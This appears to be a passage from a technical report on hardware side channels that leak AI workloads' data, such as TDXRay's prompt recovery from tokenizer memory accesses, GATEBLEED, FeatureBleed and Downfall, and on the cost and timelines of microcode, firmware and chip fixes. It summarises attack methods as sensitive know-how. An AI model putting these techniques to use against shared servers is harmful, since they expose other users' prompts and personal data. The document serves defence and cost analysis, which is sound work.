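A TEE hides the contents of memory from the operator's software, even when that software runs with full privileges. Newer processors also stop the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, which blocks the software version of the dictionary attack. The operator can still measure how long a request takes and record the size and timing of network packets. GATEBLEED's power-gating delays are also visible from outside an SGX enclave. Someone with an interposer can see which addresses the processor uses because the address lines are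 not encrypted, as Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*.

In confidential mode, Nvidia restricts precise timers and disables detailed profiling to limit such leaks, but Asad and Grunseid could still time their tests with another GPU register or an ordinary clock.

Memory-access patterns can reveal entire prompts. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used only software on the host to attack the tokenizer of a language model running inside a TDX virtual machine. Unlike the model, the tokenizer works through a prompt one piece at a time, looking up each piece in a table, so each piece leaves its own trace.

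To manage memory, the host can temporarily block a virtual machine's access to chosen memory pages. When the tokenizer tries to use a blocked page, the virtual machine stops and the host can identify the page. Hornetz and colleagues combined this with cache measurements to find the 64-byte line the tokenizer had used, which usually identified the token. This is much more precise than the method of Weiss and colleagues, which could only distinguish 64 groups of tokens.

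The researchers tested 500 one-sentence questions on each of two small models and used another language model to clean up the results. They recovered 287 questions perfectly from Llama 3.2 and 316 from Gemma 3. In a second test, with made-up personal profiles as prompts, they recovered complete credit card details in 79% of cases for Llama and 94% for Gemma.

These results assume that the attacker has already found the tokenizer's table in memory. For Llama, finding it took about six hours and thousands of prompts, and slowed the model roughly tenfold. The attacker can then reuse the locations until the program restarts. The virtual machine had a single processor core, and the researchers did not test a commercial service handling many users at once. A confidential GPU would not prevent the attack, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU.

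AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) treats the techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and Intel's threat model for TDX also excludes such side channels. *TDXRay* advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues applied this principle by building a tokenizer whose access pattern doesn't depend on the prompt.

They also propose changing the hardware so that the cache labels each line with the encryption key it belongs to. The host could then no longer use conflicts between its own reads and the virtual machine's data, which would remove two of the four signals they found. The signal from blocked pages would remain, and removing it would be awkward because the host uses the same commands for legitimate work, such as moving a virtual machine to another server.

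## What can a microcode patch change, and how much have such patches slowed computers?

Labelling cache lines with encryption keys, as Hornetz and colleagues propose, would require new circuits. But a vendor can change some of a processor's behaviour after selling it by updating its microcode. Since 2018, such patches have closed several serious leaks. They slow many programs too little to measure, but a few have lost more than a third of their speed.

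### What microcode controls

A processor breaks instructions into simpler steps called micro-operations. Fixed circuits do this for common instructions such as addition. Microcode, a set of routines in read-only memory on the chip, handles instructions that need many steps or have awkward special cases. One such instruction, gather, collects values from scattered places in memory into one wide register. Intel first built it as a microcode routine for its Haswell processors, according to *An analysis of core- and chip-level architectural features* (2017). That version was sometimes slower than hand-written code that loaded the values separately.

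A microcode update can't change the chip's built-in routines, so it diverts the processor to replacements. The chip has a little writable memory for new micro-operations and a few registers that hold addresses in the original microcode. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it runs the new version instead. An update can also change internal settings, such as whether a particular predictor is on.

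The processor checks the vendor's signature on each update before accepting it. The writable memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the firmware or the operating system has to load the update again at every start. Space is limited because each update replaces the last one and has to include the earlier fixes.

This lets a vendor close a leak by changing how a microcoded instruction behaves, switching off a feature, or giving the operating system a new command. Intel used the last method against microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), a group of attacks from 2019 that read data left in a core's internal buffers. Intel changed verw, an old and little-used instruction, so that it also empties those buffers. As Moghimi explains in *Downfall*, operating systems on older chips now run verw when they switch between programs.

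A microcode patch can't add memory or give two programs separate buffers where the chip has only one. Emptying a buffer between programs doesn't help when both run on the same core at once through simultaneous multithreading, so the operator has to turn multithreading off or control which programs share a core. Moghimi writes that only new chips fully fixed Meltdown and MDS.

Microcode can also leak secrets. It contains branches, and the processor predicts which way they will go. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) describes attacks that exploit wrong predictions.

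### From the vendor to a restarted server

A microcode patch can take almost a year to release. Moghimi reported Downfall, a leak that exploits the gather instruction, to Intel on 24 August 2022. Intel asked him to keep it confidential until August 2023, and released the microcode when the flaw became public on 8 August, 349 days after his report.

The update could then reach a server by two routes, one of which was the operating system. According to Ubuntu's *GDS Downfall* (2023), a package with the new microcode was ready on 14 August and updated kernels on 29 August. The kernels mostly report whether the fix is active and let the owner turn it off.

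The other route was through the computer's manufacturer, which builds the microcode into the firmware for each model. Microsoft told Windows users that they would typically need to get the Downfall update from the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware reports that owners could load it from the operating system only if they didn't use SGX. SGX customers also need proof that the machine has the patch. Moghimi writes that Intel has to revoke the old attestation keys and certify the processor again to provide that proof.

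A cloud operator still has to test the update and restart its servers, usually in batches. Before each restart, it must move customers' virtual machines elsewhere or interrupt them, and a long training run has to save its progress. Customers can't install microcode on the physical processor and may not be able to tell whether the operator has. The Linux kernel documentation page *GDS* lists "Unknown: Dependent on hypervisor status" as one status that Linux may report on a virtual machine.

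GPU fixes come through drivers and firmware. The driver runs on the CPU and manages the GPU, and it often loads signed firmware onto small control processors inside the GPU. It can add steps between two customers' programs, such as clearing the working memory that LeftoverLocals exposed. Installing a new driver means stopping work on the GPU, but doesn't always require restarting the server. Neither drivers nor firmware can change the GPU's caches or arithmetic circuits.

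Operators also have many other patches to install. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories in November 2026, covering over 200 vulnerabilities, and that some fixes were still pending or unavailable. OffSeq's automated summary of that article, also titled *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026), says that AMD expects to deliver some updates as late as 2027. The affected products include AMD's Instinct accelerators, which many companies use for AI. Intel does not plan to patch BigDL, its discontinued AI library, and advises users to uninstall it.

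Most of the flaws in the summary are ordinary programming errors. The three critical ones are in software that moves TDX virtual machines between servers. Vendors can usually fix such errors without the slowdown that comes with closing a side channel, but operators still have to test and install the updates.

### How Meltdown and Spectre work

The modern record of slowdowns from patches starts with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that researchers made public in January 2018. Both exploit the way processors avoid waiting. If a step is slow, the processor carries on with the instructions that will probably come next, and discards their results if they shouldn't have run. These discarded instructions, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) calls "transient", can still leave traces in the cache.

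In Meltdown, the attacker's program tries to read a byte of the operating system's memory. The processor blocks the read, but a vulnerable chip first passes the byte to the instructions that follow. Those instructions use the byte to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's memory and read from it, which loads the data there into the cache. The processor then cancels all of this work, but the data stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each place, and the fastest one reveals the byte's value.

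In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes the victim's own program to make the forbidden read. Suppose a program checks that a user-supplied number is within the length of a list before looking up that entry. The attacker sends valid numbers until the processor's predictor predicts that the check will pass, then sends a number that is far too large. Before the check finishes, the processor reads whatever is at that position, which could be a password. If the program then uses the value to choose another memory address, the attacker can recover it from the cache in the same way. Another version makes the processor mispredict indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs.

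The main Meltdown patch was a change to operating systems. It removes most of the operating system's memory from the address tables in use while an ordinary program runs, leaving little of it for the program to read. But the processor must then switch tables every time a program asks the operating system for something. Programs that constantly use the network or disk slow down the most.

Spectre has no single patch. Kaspersky's *Retbleed attack, or Spectre strikes back* describes two defences for indirect branches. Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS) is a processor feature that keeps less privileged programs from influencing predictions in more privileged code. Google engineers developed the other, Retpoline, which has compilers replace indirect branches with return instructions. Kaspersky cites research in which a varied set of Spectre patches slowed a system by up to 25%.

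In *RETBLEED* (2022), Wikner and Razavi showed that processors can also mispredict return instructions, so retpoline alone was not enough. The fix changed 68 files in the Linux kernel, according to *Retbleed*, their web page on the attack. They reported overheads of 14% for the AMD patches and 39% for the Intel patches. Intel told IT Pro that Windows already had the necessary protections.

Randal (2023) warns in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that these slowdowns could build up over many generations of hardware as vendors add new layers and keep the old ones. She finds that Spectre-type leaks have been much harder to stop than Meltdown-type leaks, which have been manageable.

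### Downfall and AI software

The gather instruction can collect up to 16 values scattered across memory, which makes it useful in numerical code. The values may arrive at different times, so the processor seems to hold them in a temporary buffer shared by both programs on a core. Moghimi found that a delayed gather briefly passes old data from this buffer, which may belong to another program, to the instructions that follow. The attacker's code uses this data to leave a trace in the cache before the processor discards the data, as in Meltdown.

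Moghimi used this to steal encryption keys from another virtual machine on the same core in less than ten seconds. Intel's earlier command for emptying buffers didn't help, because it doesn't clear this one. The victim doesn't have to use gather, because ordinary memory copying can put data in the same buffer, and so can saving a program's registers when the processor switches to another program.

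Moghimi discusses four ways to stop the leak on existing chips:

- Turning off simultaneous multithreading blocks the attack only while two programs run at once. Data can still leak when the processor switches between them.
- Removing the instructions that put secrets in the buffer could disrupt programs, and missing even one would leave a gap.
- Disabling gather would slow or break software that depends on it.
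- Preventing gather from passing on data too early keeps the instruction working, but makes it slower.

Intel chose the last option. Owners of machines without the new microcode can instead set Linux to turn off the whole AVX family of vector instructions, but according to the documentation, some programs will break.

Earlier patches had mostly slowed programs that often call the operating system. Larabel (2023), in *Initial Benchmarks Of The Intel Downfall Mitigation Performance Impact*, points out that the Downfall patch can also slow pure computation, which includes running an AI model on a CPU. Intel warned that the patch could reduce performance by up to 50% in extreme cases.

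Larabel tested the patch for Phoronix, a Linux news and benchmarking site. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Downfall Mitigations Drop Performance Up to 39%, Tests Show* summarises his results. On a server with two Ice Lake Xeons, a group of programs that included the AI packages DeepSparse and Tencent's NCNN lost up to 17% of their speed. DeepSparse lost up to 20% on an older Cascade Lake server. The largest loss was 39%, for the image-rendering program OSPRay on a laptop processor. OpenVKL, another graphics package, lost only 6% on the Ice Lake server.

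Phoronix's *The Downfall Mitigation Impact For Xeon E-2300 Series On Linux 6.5* reports a later test in which a smaller server ran the affected programs, including DeepSparse, at about 91% of its former speed. Turning the patch off restored the speed.

If a patch cuts throughput by 20%, a company that runs models on CPUs needs 25% more servers to handle the same traffic. The results are weak evidence about large models on GPUs, where the CPU does much less of the arithmetic. DeepSparse may also be an unusually bad case, because it is designed for networks with most of their weights removed, and the remaining values can be scattered in memory.

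Owners can regain the speed by turning off the patch and giving up its protection. On his Downfall website, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Moghimi calls this "a bad idea" even for programs that don't use vector instructions, because many common operations leave data in the buffer. On 1 September 2023, Microsoft removed its instructions for turning the patch off, saying the option was no longer available. Linux still has the switch, but according to its documentation, cloud operators should not let customers use it, because a customer could turn the patch off, steal another customer's data and turn it back on.

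The attack requires an unpatched processor and a victim program that leaves valuable data in a vector register. *Analyzing Vector Register Usage in Linux Packages* (2026) examines how often real software might do so. Intel says its newer designs, including the fourth-generation Xeon, are not affected. Moghimi notes that this seems to be a side effect of a redesign, not a security measure. Kalyanapu and colleagues later demonstrated GATEBLEED on the fourth-generation Xeon.

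### Why averages mislead

Vendors often say that a patch will slow programs only slightly, and for most programs they are right. Ubuntu expected the Downfall patch to have minimal impact on most server and desktop benchmarks, because those benchmarks rarely use gather instructions, but it named machine-learning libraries among the exceptions.

The difference comes from how much time a program spends on the operation that the patch slows. If that share is *f*, and the operation takes *k* times as long after the patch, then:

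new running time / old running time = 1 + *f* × (*k* − 1)

If a patch makes an operation ten times slower, a program that spends 2% of its time on that operation takes 18% longer to run. A program that spends 0.05% of its time on it takes less than half a percent longer, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Averaging results across programs can hide a large slowdown in one of them. If one program in a set of 50 loses 39% of its speed and the others lose nothing, the average loss is under 1%.

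*Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) describes a Spectre attack of the same name that leaked the operating system's memory on six generations of Intel processors. The researchers measured up to 2.7% overhead from Intel's microcode patch on an Alder Lake processor, and between 1.6% and 8.3% from software alternatives, as quoted in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*.

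Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) puts the effect on standard benchmarks within normal variation and calls microbenchmarks artificial. CyberInsider reports that the researchers' 2.7% figure comes from lmbench, which times basic operations such as calls to the operating system. Both results can be correct. Most programs spend little time on such calls, so Intel's figure is a better guide for a typical user, while the researchers' figure is better for software that makes them constantly.

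The slowdown from turning off simultaneous multithreading varies even more. Moghimi cites a 2011 Intel article for the estimate that multithreading makes a computer 30% faster, so turning it off would make the computer about 23% slower (1 − 1/1.3). But in Intel's tests of the 2019 MDS patches, a desktop Core i9-9900K with the patches on and multithreading off was within 2% of its original speed, according to TechPowerUp. That chip has eight cores, more than many desktop programs can use. TechPowerUp expected a much larger slowdown on older chips with two cores, and a busy server may also have no idle cores. PC Gamer's *Intel posts benchmarks showing performance impact of new CPU flaws* called Intel's benchmarks "cherry-picked".

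The size of the slowdown depends on the processor as well as the program. 3DTested's *AMD CPUs See Less Than 10% Performance Drop From Revised Spectre-v2 Mitigations* reports Phoronix's tests of a Spectre defence from 2022. Networking speed fell by 5.3% on an AMD Ryzen 9 5950X and by 26.7% on an Intel Core i9-12900K. On a mobile Ryzen chip, the same defence reduced networking speed by 9.2% and performance in a stress test by 22%.

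| Patch or setting | Reported cost | Workload or machine | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre patches combined | Up to 25% | Varied set of patches on one system | Research cited by Kaspersky |
| Multithreading off | About 23% | General estimate | Calculated from a figure in Moghimi |
| MDS patches, multithreading off | Under 2% | Desktop programs, Core i9-9900K | Intel, reported by TechPowerUp |
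| Revised Spectre defence, 2022 | 5.3% and 26.7% | Networking, on an AMD and an Intel desktop chip | Phoronix, reported by 3DTested |
| Retbleed | 14% and 39% | Linux, on AMD and Intel | Wikner and Razavi |
| Downfall | Up to 20% | AI inference with DeepSparse, Cascade Lake server | Phoronix, reported by Tom's Hardware |
| Downfall | 19–39% | Image rendering with OSPRay, laptop chip | Phoronix, reported by Tom's Hardware |
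| Branch Privilege Injection | Up to 2.7% | System operations in lmbench, Alder Lake | Rüegge and colleagues |
| Branch Privilege Injection | Within normal variation | Standard benchmarks | Intel |

The percentages are not all directly comparable, because an overhead usually means extra time, while the Downfall results are losses of speed. A program that loses 39% of its speed takes 64% longer to do the same work, so the worst Downfall result is probably more severe than the 39% for Retbleed. Most of the figures are also worst cases. An operator can't add them up to find the total slowdown from several patches, because the effects may overlap and no real service consists entirely of the worst-affected operation.

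### Removing Spectre protections from GPU software

In 2025, Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, decided that a set of protections in Intel's Compute Runtime no longer justified the slowdown they caused. The Compute Runtime is the software that lets programs use Intel GPUs for general calculations, including AI. Leaving the protections out made GPU computing up to 20% faster, so they had been slowing it by up to 17%.

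These protections were in software, not the chip's microcode, so Canonical could remove them by changing a build option called NEO_DISABLE_MITIGATIONS. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* quotes Larabel's report that the change would probably be ready for Ubuntu 25.10. Wccftech's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance* reports that Intel was already distributing its own builds without the protections.

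Intel and Canonical argued that the Linux kernel already defends against Spectre, so the second layer added too little security to justify the slowdown. They also said, in a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025), that the software warns anyone who runs a modified kernel without those defences. Schneier agrees with the decision because Spectre attacks are hard to carry out and attackers have much easier options. Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance*, however, describes the remaining risk as unknown.

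The argument depends on the kernel's protection being sufficient, so it doesn't justify turning off a patch that is the only defence against a leak. Intel's microcode is the only defence against Downfall on most affected machines. In 2025 Intel said it knew of no real-world exploits of transient execution vulnerabilities, which applies to both cases. That is some reason to accept the risk on a machine that runs only the operator's own trusted software. It is a weaker reason on a server shared by strangers, because the operator can't know what other customers' programs will do.

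## What would it cost to stop the leaks that are specific to AI?

Most of the fixes that researchers propose for GATEBLEED, FeatureBleed and TranScope need no new silicon, and some reduce speed or increase power use by only a few per cent. This conflicts with the claim in *GATEBLEED* that the flaw "cannot be fixed with a simple software update" and probably needs hardware changes that take years. The same paper proposes fixes in microcode and the operating system, and Lenovo had released a partial firmware fix 16 months before the researchers presented the paper.

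### Keeping the wake-up delay constant

GATEBLEED works because AMX takes longer to wake the longer it has been idle. If every multiplication had the same delay, an attacker would learn nothing from timing one. Intel could lock AMX fully on, so that programs never wait for it to wake, or lock it in its deepest power-saving stage, so that every multiplication waits about 10 microseconds. It could also lock AMX in a stage in between.

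Such a lock would have to come from Intel as microcode or from a server maker as firmware. Kalyanapu and colleagues also suggest that Intel let the operating system choose a setting for each program, so that only sensitive work incurs the protection's overhead.

Another option is for the operating system to power AMX off whenever a core switches between programs. The attacker's first multiplication would then be slow whatever the victim did. It is unclear who could deploy this. The original paper suggests using an existing instruction that releases AMX's registers, which would need only an operating system update. But Kalyanapu and colleagues write in their 2026 follow-up article that software alone can't reach AMX's power controls.

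The table gives the costs from the original paper. The last column combines them, because a slower program also draws power for longer:

extra energy per job = (1 + extra power) × (1 + extra time) − 1

| Defence | Who could deploy it | Extra power | Extra time | Extra energy per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMX always on | Intel or a server maker | 12% | None reported | 12% |
| Locked at the first intermediate stage | Intel or a server maker | 8.1% | 2.5% | 11% |
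| Locked at the second intermediate stage | Intel or a server maker | 5% | 11.1% | 17% |
| Locked at the deepest stage | Intel or a server maker | None | 35% | 35% |
| Reset at each switch, under 10 switches per second | Operating system developers, perhaps with Intel | Under 2% | Under 2% | About 4% at most |
| Reset at each switch, near 1,000 switches per second | Operating system developers, perhaps with Intel | 11.6% | 30% | 45% |

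Locking AMX in the deepest stage adds no power but uses the most energy of the four locks. Keeping AMX on is faster than locking it in the second intermediate stage and uses less energy for the same work, so that stage makes sense only for an operator whose power supply is nearly at its limit.

A busy AI model would probably slow down by more than the test program's 35%. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles when AMX is on and 20,000, or 400 times as long, when AMX has to wake from its deepest stage. If a program normally spends a share *f* of its time on these multiplications and each one takes 400 times as long, its running time grows by a factor of 1 + 399 × *f*. A 35% slowdown implies that the test program spent only about 0.09% of its time on them, and the result for the second intermediate stage, which has a 6,000-cycle delay, implies nearly the same share. A model that spent 10% of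 its time on them would take about 41 times as long to run. The slowdown would be much smaller if AMX woke once for a whole series of multiplications and switched off straight afterwards.

Kalyanapu and colleagues report that resets add 30% overhead, which seems too high. One wake-up takes about 10 microseconds, so 1,000 per second would add about 10 milliseconds, or 1%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so a careful implementation might do better.

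The number of switches matters because GATEBLEED's attacker has to take turns on the core with the victim. If each turn lasts a few milliseconds, the core switches hundreds of times per second. For 10 to 500 switches per second, the follow-up article gives a power overhead of 2% to 9% and recommends resets as practical. Resets stop the attacks on AI models, but they don't stop a program from using AMX to magnify small timing differences, or the remote attack that steals memory, because neither requires the core to switch programs.

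The two publications report different results for the locks. For the deepest stage, the original reports 35% more running time and no extra power, while a chart in the follow-up article shows overheads of 33% and 16%, one in power and the other in running time. The chart also shows that the fully-on stage adds no overhead and stops none of the attacks, but according to the article's text, keeping AMX on closes the leak and uses 2% to 12% more power. These percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

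### How much electricity would a data centre need?

The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own power measurements. The difference between AMX fully on and its deepest stage was only 3.6 watts, or about 2.6%, while 12% of 142 watts is 17 watts, nearly five times as much. Kalyanapu and colleagues don't explain how the two figures relate. They may have calculated the 12% against a program that never uses AMX, since they ran one for comparison. If so, the figure would include the power used for the multiplications themselves and overstate the extra power needed just to keep AMX on.

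Suppose a company has 10,000 servers with two processors each. At 142 watts each, the 20,000 processors draw 2.84 megawatts. If AMX is always at its deepest stage and each job takes 35% longer, the company needs 3,500 more servers to do the same work.

| Choice | Extra power for processors | Extra energy per year |
|---|---|---|
| AMX always on, at the reported 12% | 0.34 MW | About 3,000 MWh |
| AMX always on, at the measured 3.6 watts | 0.07 MW | About 630 MWh |
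| AMX always at the deepest stage, with 3,500 more servers | 1.0 MW | About 8,700 MWh |

At an assumed price of $80 per MWh, the 12% would cost about $240,000 a year, or $12 per processor. The 3,500 extra servers would cost $35 million at an assumed $10,000 each, before electricity. The example leaves out cooling and assumes the processors are busy all year. Even so, keeping AMX on looks affordable for a company that could pay for 10,000 servers.

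The conflict between privacy, speed and power is mild for AMX but could become severe for future accelerators that rely more on power gating. Kalyanapu and colleagues cite ReGate, a 2025 design that uses power gating to cut the power draw of neural processing units by up to 32.8%, with a slowdown of only 0.5%. Switching the gating off on such a chip would raise its power draw by up to 49% (1/0.672 − 1).

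### Changing the model instead

Developers who can't change the chip can make their model use AMX equally for every input. In a mixture of experts, this means running every expert and discarding the unneeded results. Kalyanapu and colleagues give the example of a model that normally runs two of its 16 experts. Running all 16 would take up to eight times as long.

This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it applies only to the expert layers. If those layers do 60% of a model's work, the total work rises about fivefold. The increase would be larger for models with more experts. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which selects six of 64 experts in each expert layer, would do nearly 11 times as much work in those layers.

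Making the experts the same size adds far less overhead, and many models already do this. GATEBLEED's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when two experts differed by only two layers. Equal sizes don't protect against attacks such as MoEcho, which tell experts apart by their location in memory.

The developer of a model with early exits can remove them. Suppose half of all inputs leave a 24-layer model after layer 12. The average input then uses 18 layers, so sending every input through all 24 takes about a third more computation. Without early exits, neither GATEBLEED nor timing the model's replies can reveal where an input left the model.

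A compiler could instead add dummy AMX multiplications to the shorter path. Kalyanapu and colleagues say on their research poster that this would use 8% to 12% more power and provide partial protection. Developers would first have to find the places where a private value controls AMX, and the researchers found more than a dozen in popular libraries. Developers could add the dummy work only where it is needed, but any place they missed would still leak.

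Several simpler measures don't work. AMX's delays remained when the researchers varied the processor's power limit from 126 to 454 watts. Turning off simultaneous multithreading doesn't help either, because GATEBLEED doesn't rely on two programs competing for AMX at once. Hiding the delay by making clocks less precise would mean reducing their resolution 20,000-fold, from 0.5 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds.

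### What did Lenovo's firmware change?

The researchers reported GATEBLEED to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024. In June 2024, Lenovo released version 3.20 of its UEFI firmware (build ESE126H) and marked it critical. This is the only released fix the researchers name.

The original paper and the follow-up article differ slightly on what the firmware does. According to the paper, it stops the most critical attacks, particularly those that use "power gates 3, 4, or 5". AMX has only four power-saving stages, so this numbering probably counts the fully powered state as the first. If so, the firmware would remove the delays of 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles. According to the follow-up article, it removes only the two deepest stages, which would leave the 6,000-cycle delay in place.

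On either account, the 600-cycle delay remains, so an attacker on the same core can still tell whether AMX has been idle. Kalyanapu and colleagues call the update a "remote-only fix" and say that local membership inference still works. The update only partly blocks even the remote attack. It therefore mainly protects data in the server's memory, and an attacker on the same core can still learn what was in a model's training data.

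*TRANSCOPE*, a later paper by the same group (Kalyanapu and colleagues), seems to suggest otherwise. It says GATEBLEED requires an "unpatched" AMX but doesn't say which patch. The follow-up article is more specific about Lenovo's update, so it is the better source.

Neither publication reports how the update affects speed or power use. The power measurements suggest that any penalty is small. Removing the deepest stages would add at most 3.6 watts, the gap between AMX on and AMX at its deepest stage, and programs would wait less for the unit to wake.

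It is unclear whether other server makers followed. The researchers name no others, and they don't say whether Lenovo changed a setting of its own or included new microcode from Intel. If Intel supplied the change, other makers could have shipped it without mentioning GATEBLEED. Owners can check their servers with the published test code, which the researchers say reproduces their results within 40 minutes.

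An operating system update may also have had some effect. In the original paper's list of tested settings, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.5 has the same mark as the new Lenovo firmware, while the attack is marked as fully working on version 9.4. The researchers don't explain the change.

Lenovo's update shows that firmware can remove some power stages from chips that customers already own. This weakens the claim that GATEBLEED needs a redesign, although nobody has shown that firmware can remove all the stages. The case for new chips is stronger for owners who want to stop the leak and keep the full power saving.

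### Skipped zeros and delayed replies

FeatureBleed relies on chips finishing sooner when they can skip multiplications by zero, so keeping AMX on wouldn't stop it. A chipmaker could remove the leak by making the chip do every multiplication. Asher and colleagues estimate that this would raise the energy for each AMX operation by up to 25% and double the time a model takes to answer.

The 25% comes from comparing operations on different numbers, not from switching the feature off. An AMX operation used 12 nanojoules when all the numbers were zero and 15 when all were one. Real data is a mixture, so 25% is an upper limit. If energy rises steadily with the share of non-zero numbers, the increase would be 19% to 22% for data with 80% to 90% zeros, as in the hospital records that the researchers used, and 2% for data with 10% zeros. Skipping may not explain the whole gap either, since circuits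 generally use less energy when the numbers passing through them don't change. The researchers give no measurement to support the doubling in time.

Padding is cheaper, and the company running the service can add it without a chipmaker's help. The server finishes its work but holds each reply until the longest possible running time has passed. Asher and colleagues report an average slowdown of 7.24% on the hospital records across three types of hardware. They claim that padding uses no extra energy apart from the power the machine draws while idle.

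A slowdown of 7.24% means the average request already took about 93% of the longest time. Padding would add more delay in a service whose running times vary widely, for example because some database lookups are slow. Users would wait longer, but a finished reply doesn't occupy the chip while it waits, so the server could work on other requests and the company might need few or no extra servers. The researchers don't report repeating the attack on padded replies.

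Padding protects only against attackers who time the reply, so it doesn't stop GATEBLEED or TranScope.

### Proposals without a price

Kalyanapu and colleagues propose several defences against TranScope but report no measured cost for any of them. They also don't show how much each would reduce the attack's accuracy.

They first recommend restricting changes to the tokenizer when a developer adapts a model to new data. This would be cheap, but their experiments suggest it wouldn't be enough. The attack distinguished film reviews from gibberish with 81% to 100% accuracy on models with standard tokenizers.

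They also suggest sorting an input's tokens by number so that familiar and unfamiliar inputs use memory in more similar ways. Looking tokens up in that order would shorten the jumps between rows of the embedding table. But the model would still read the same rows, so an unfamiliar text whose rows are spread over more memory pages would still need more address translations.

A more ambitious idea is "constant-footprint execution", in which every input takes the same time, uses the same energy and the same processor circuits, and causes the same number of memory translations. One way to equalise the table lookups would be to read the whole table for every input. For the 110-million-parameter BERT, whose table has about 30,500 rows of 3,072 bytes, that means reading 94 MB. At an assumed 10 GB per second, this would add about 9 milliseconds to a run that takes about 13 milliseconds at the processor's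 top speed. Other differences would remain, because at least 27 counters varied between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The researchers suggest that future processors reserve part of the TLB for embedding tables. They also suggest putting the tables on large memory pages, which doesn't require a new chip. Intel's server processors already support 1 GB pages, and BERT's whole table would fit on one. Every lookup would then use the same translation, although different rows would still leave different traces in the cache.

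The simplest defence for a model on a shared server is to deny other users access to the performance counters. This costs the operator almost nothing, but it doesn't help a developer who ships a closed model to customers, because the owner of a computer controls access to its counters.

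## Why does a redesigned chip take years to reach users?

An operator can restrict access to performance counters on existing servers, but fixing some other leaks requires new circuits. For example, microcode can't stop the repeated ciphertext that TEE.fail exploits. In NC State's announcement of GATEBLEED, Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz, the paper's corresponding author, says a hardware redesign "takes years to propagate into new CPUs".

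The history of Meltdown broadly supports her. Intel's first server processor with a hardware fix went on general sale about 15 months after the attack became public. Replacing half of the affected servers probably took another two and a half to three years. Manufacturing accounts for only a few months of this. Most of the delay comes from companies' chip design schedules and how long owners keep their servers.

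### From a private report to a finished chip

The process usually starts when researchers privately report a leak to the vendor. The vendor reproduces the leak, works out which circuit causes it and decides whether a patch is enough. Meanwhile, it asks the researchers to keep the flaw secret. Intel had almost a year to prepare for Downfall and about six months for Meltdown. During this time users don't know they are exposed, but the vendor's designers can start work before most attackers learn of the flaw.

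If the vendor decides on a redesign, its engineers change the circuit and then verify the new design, mostly in simulation. Verification is slow because a change to one part of a processor can break another. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects, found that verification takes about half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule.

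The company then sends the finished layout to a factory, a step known as tape-out. The factory makes masks, patterned plates for printing each layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer. A full set for an advanced process costs millions of dollars, so companies prefer to combine many changes before paying for new masks.

Printing a chip's layers takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (2021, republished by EMSNow). Assembly, testing and packaging can take another six weeks. ECIA, a trade body for electronic components, gives a similar estimate of four to eight weeks for assembly and testing. An advanced processor therefore takes roughly 20 to 26 weeks to make.

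The first chips to come back from the factory often have faults. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on chips reported that their first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most needed several versions. Each extra version adds about five or six months if it goes through the whole factory process, plus the time to find and correct the fault.

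Those percentages are only a rough guide to security fixes. Only 320 of the 604 participants worked on this kind of chip, so 5% is about 16 people. A small change to a working processor is also more likely to succeed than a new design. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* describes a longer decline in first-time success, from about 30% to 24% and then 14%. But the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, which may explain part of the drop to 14%.

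Once a version of the chip works, the vendor spends months testing it with different software and memory and at different temperatures. Server makers check it in their own machines and adapt their firmware. Large cloud companies run trials before they place big orders. Some of this work can overlap with manufacturing, because vendors send early samples to important customers.

### Small revisions and new generations

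A vendor can also release a revised version, known as a stepping, of a chip already on sale. If the fix changes only the wiring, the factory can keep the masks for the transistors and replace a few others. It can also start from wafers that it set aside before adding the wiring, which saves several weeks.

Intel redesigned a faulty chip very quickly in 2011. In January, it announced that a support chip for its Sandy Bridge processors could gradually lose the connection to some disk drives. Intel stopped shipments, changed the wiring and began shipping corrected chips in February. It estimated the cost of repairs and replacements at $700 million. This is a best case for how fast a redesigned chip can arrive, because the flaw was a reliability problem in one small circuit.

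Steppings can also close leaks. Intel first sold the Core i9-9900K in a version that needed the MDS patches, and later in a version with the fix in its circuits. When researchers made MDS public in May 2019, some Intel chips on sale already had hardware fixes.

A finished chip layout has little room for large additions, so giving two programs separate buffers, or storing a counter for every block of encrypted memory, would probably have to wait for a new generation.

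A new chip generation takes several years to design, so vendors work on more than one at a time. While one is on sale, engineers are testing the next and designing the one after it. They reuse many circuits, so a flaw in the current chip is often in the next one too. By the time researchers find the flaw, the next chip may already be at the factory. Changing its design would delay a product that customers have planned to buy, so a large fix usually goes into the generation after it.

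### The Meltdown redesign

Meltdown is a fairly fast example of a hardware fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | Google researchers report the flaws to Intel in private |
| January 2018 | Meltdown and Spectre become public |
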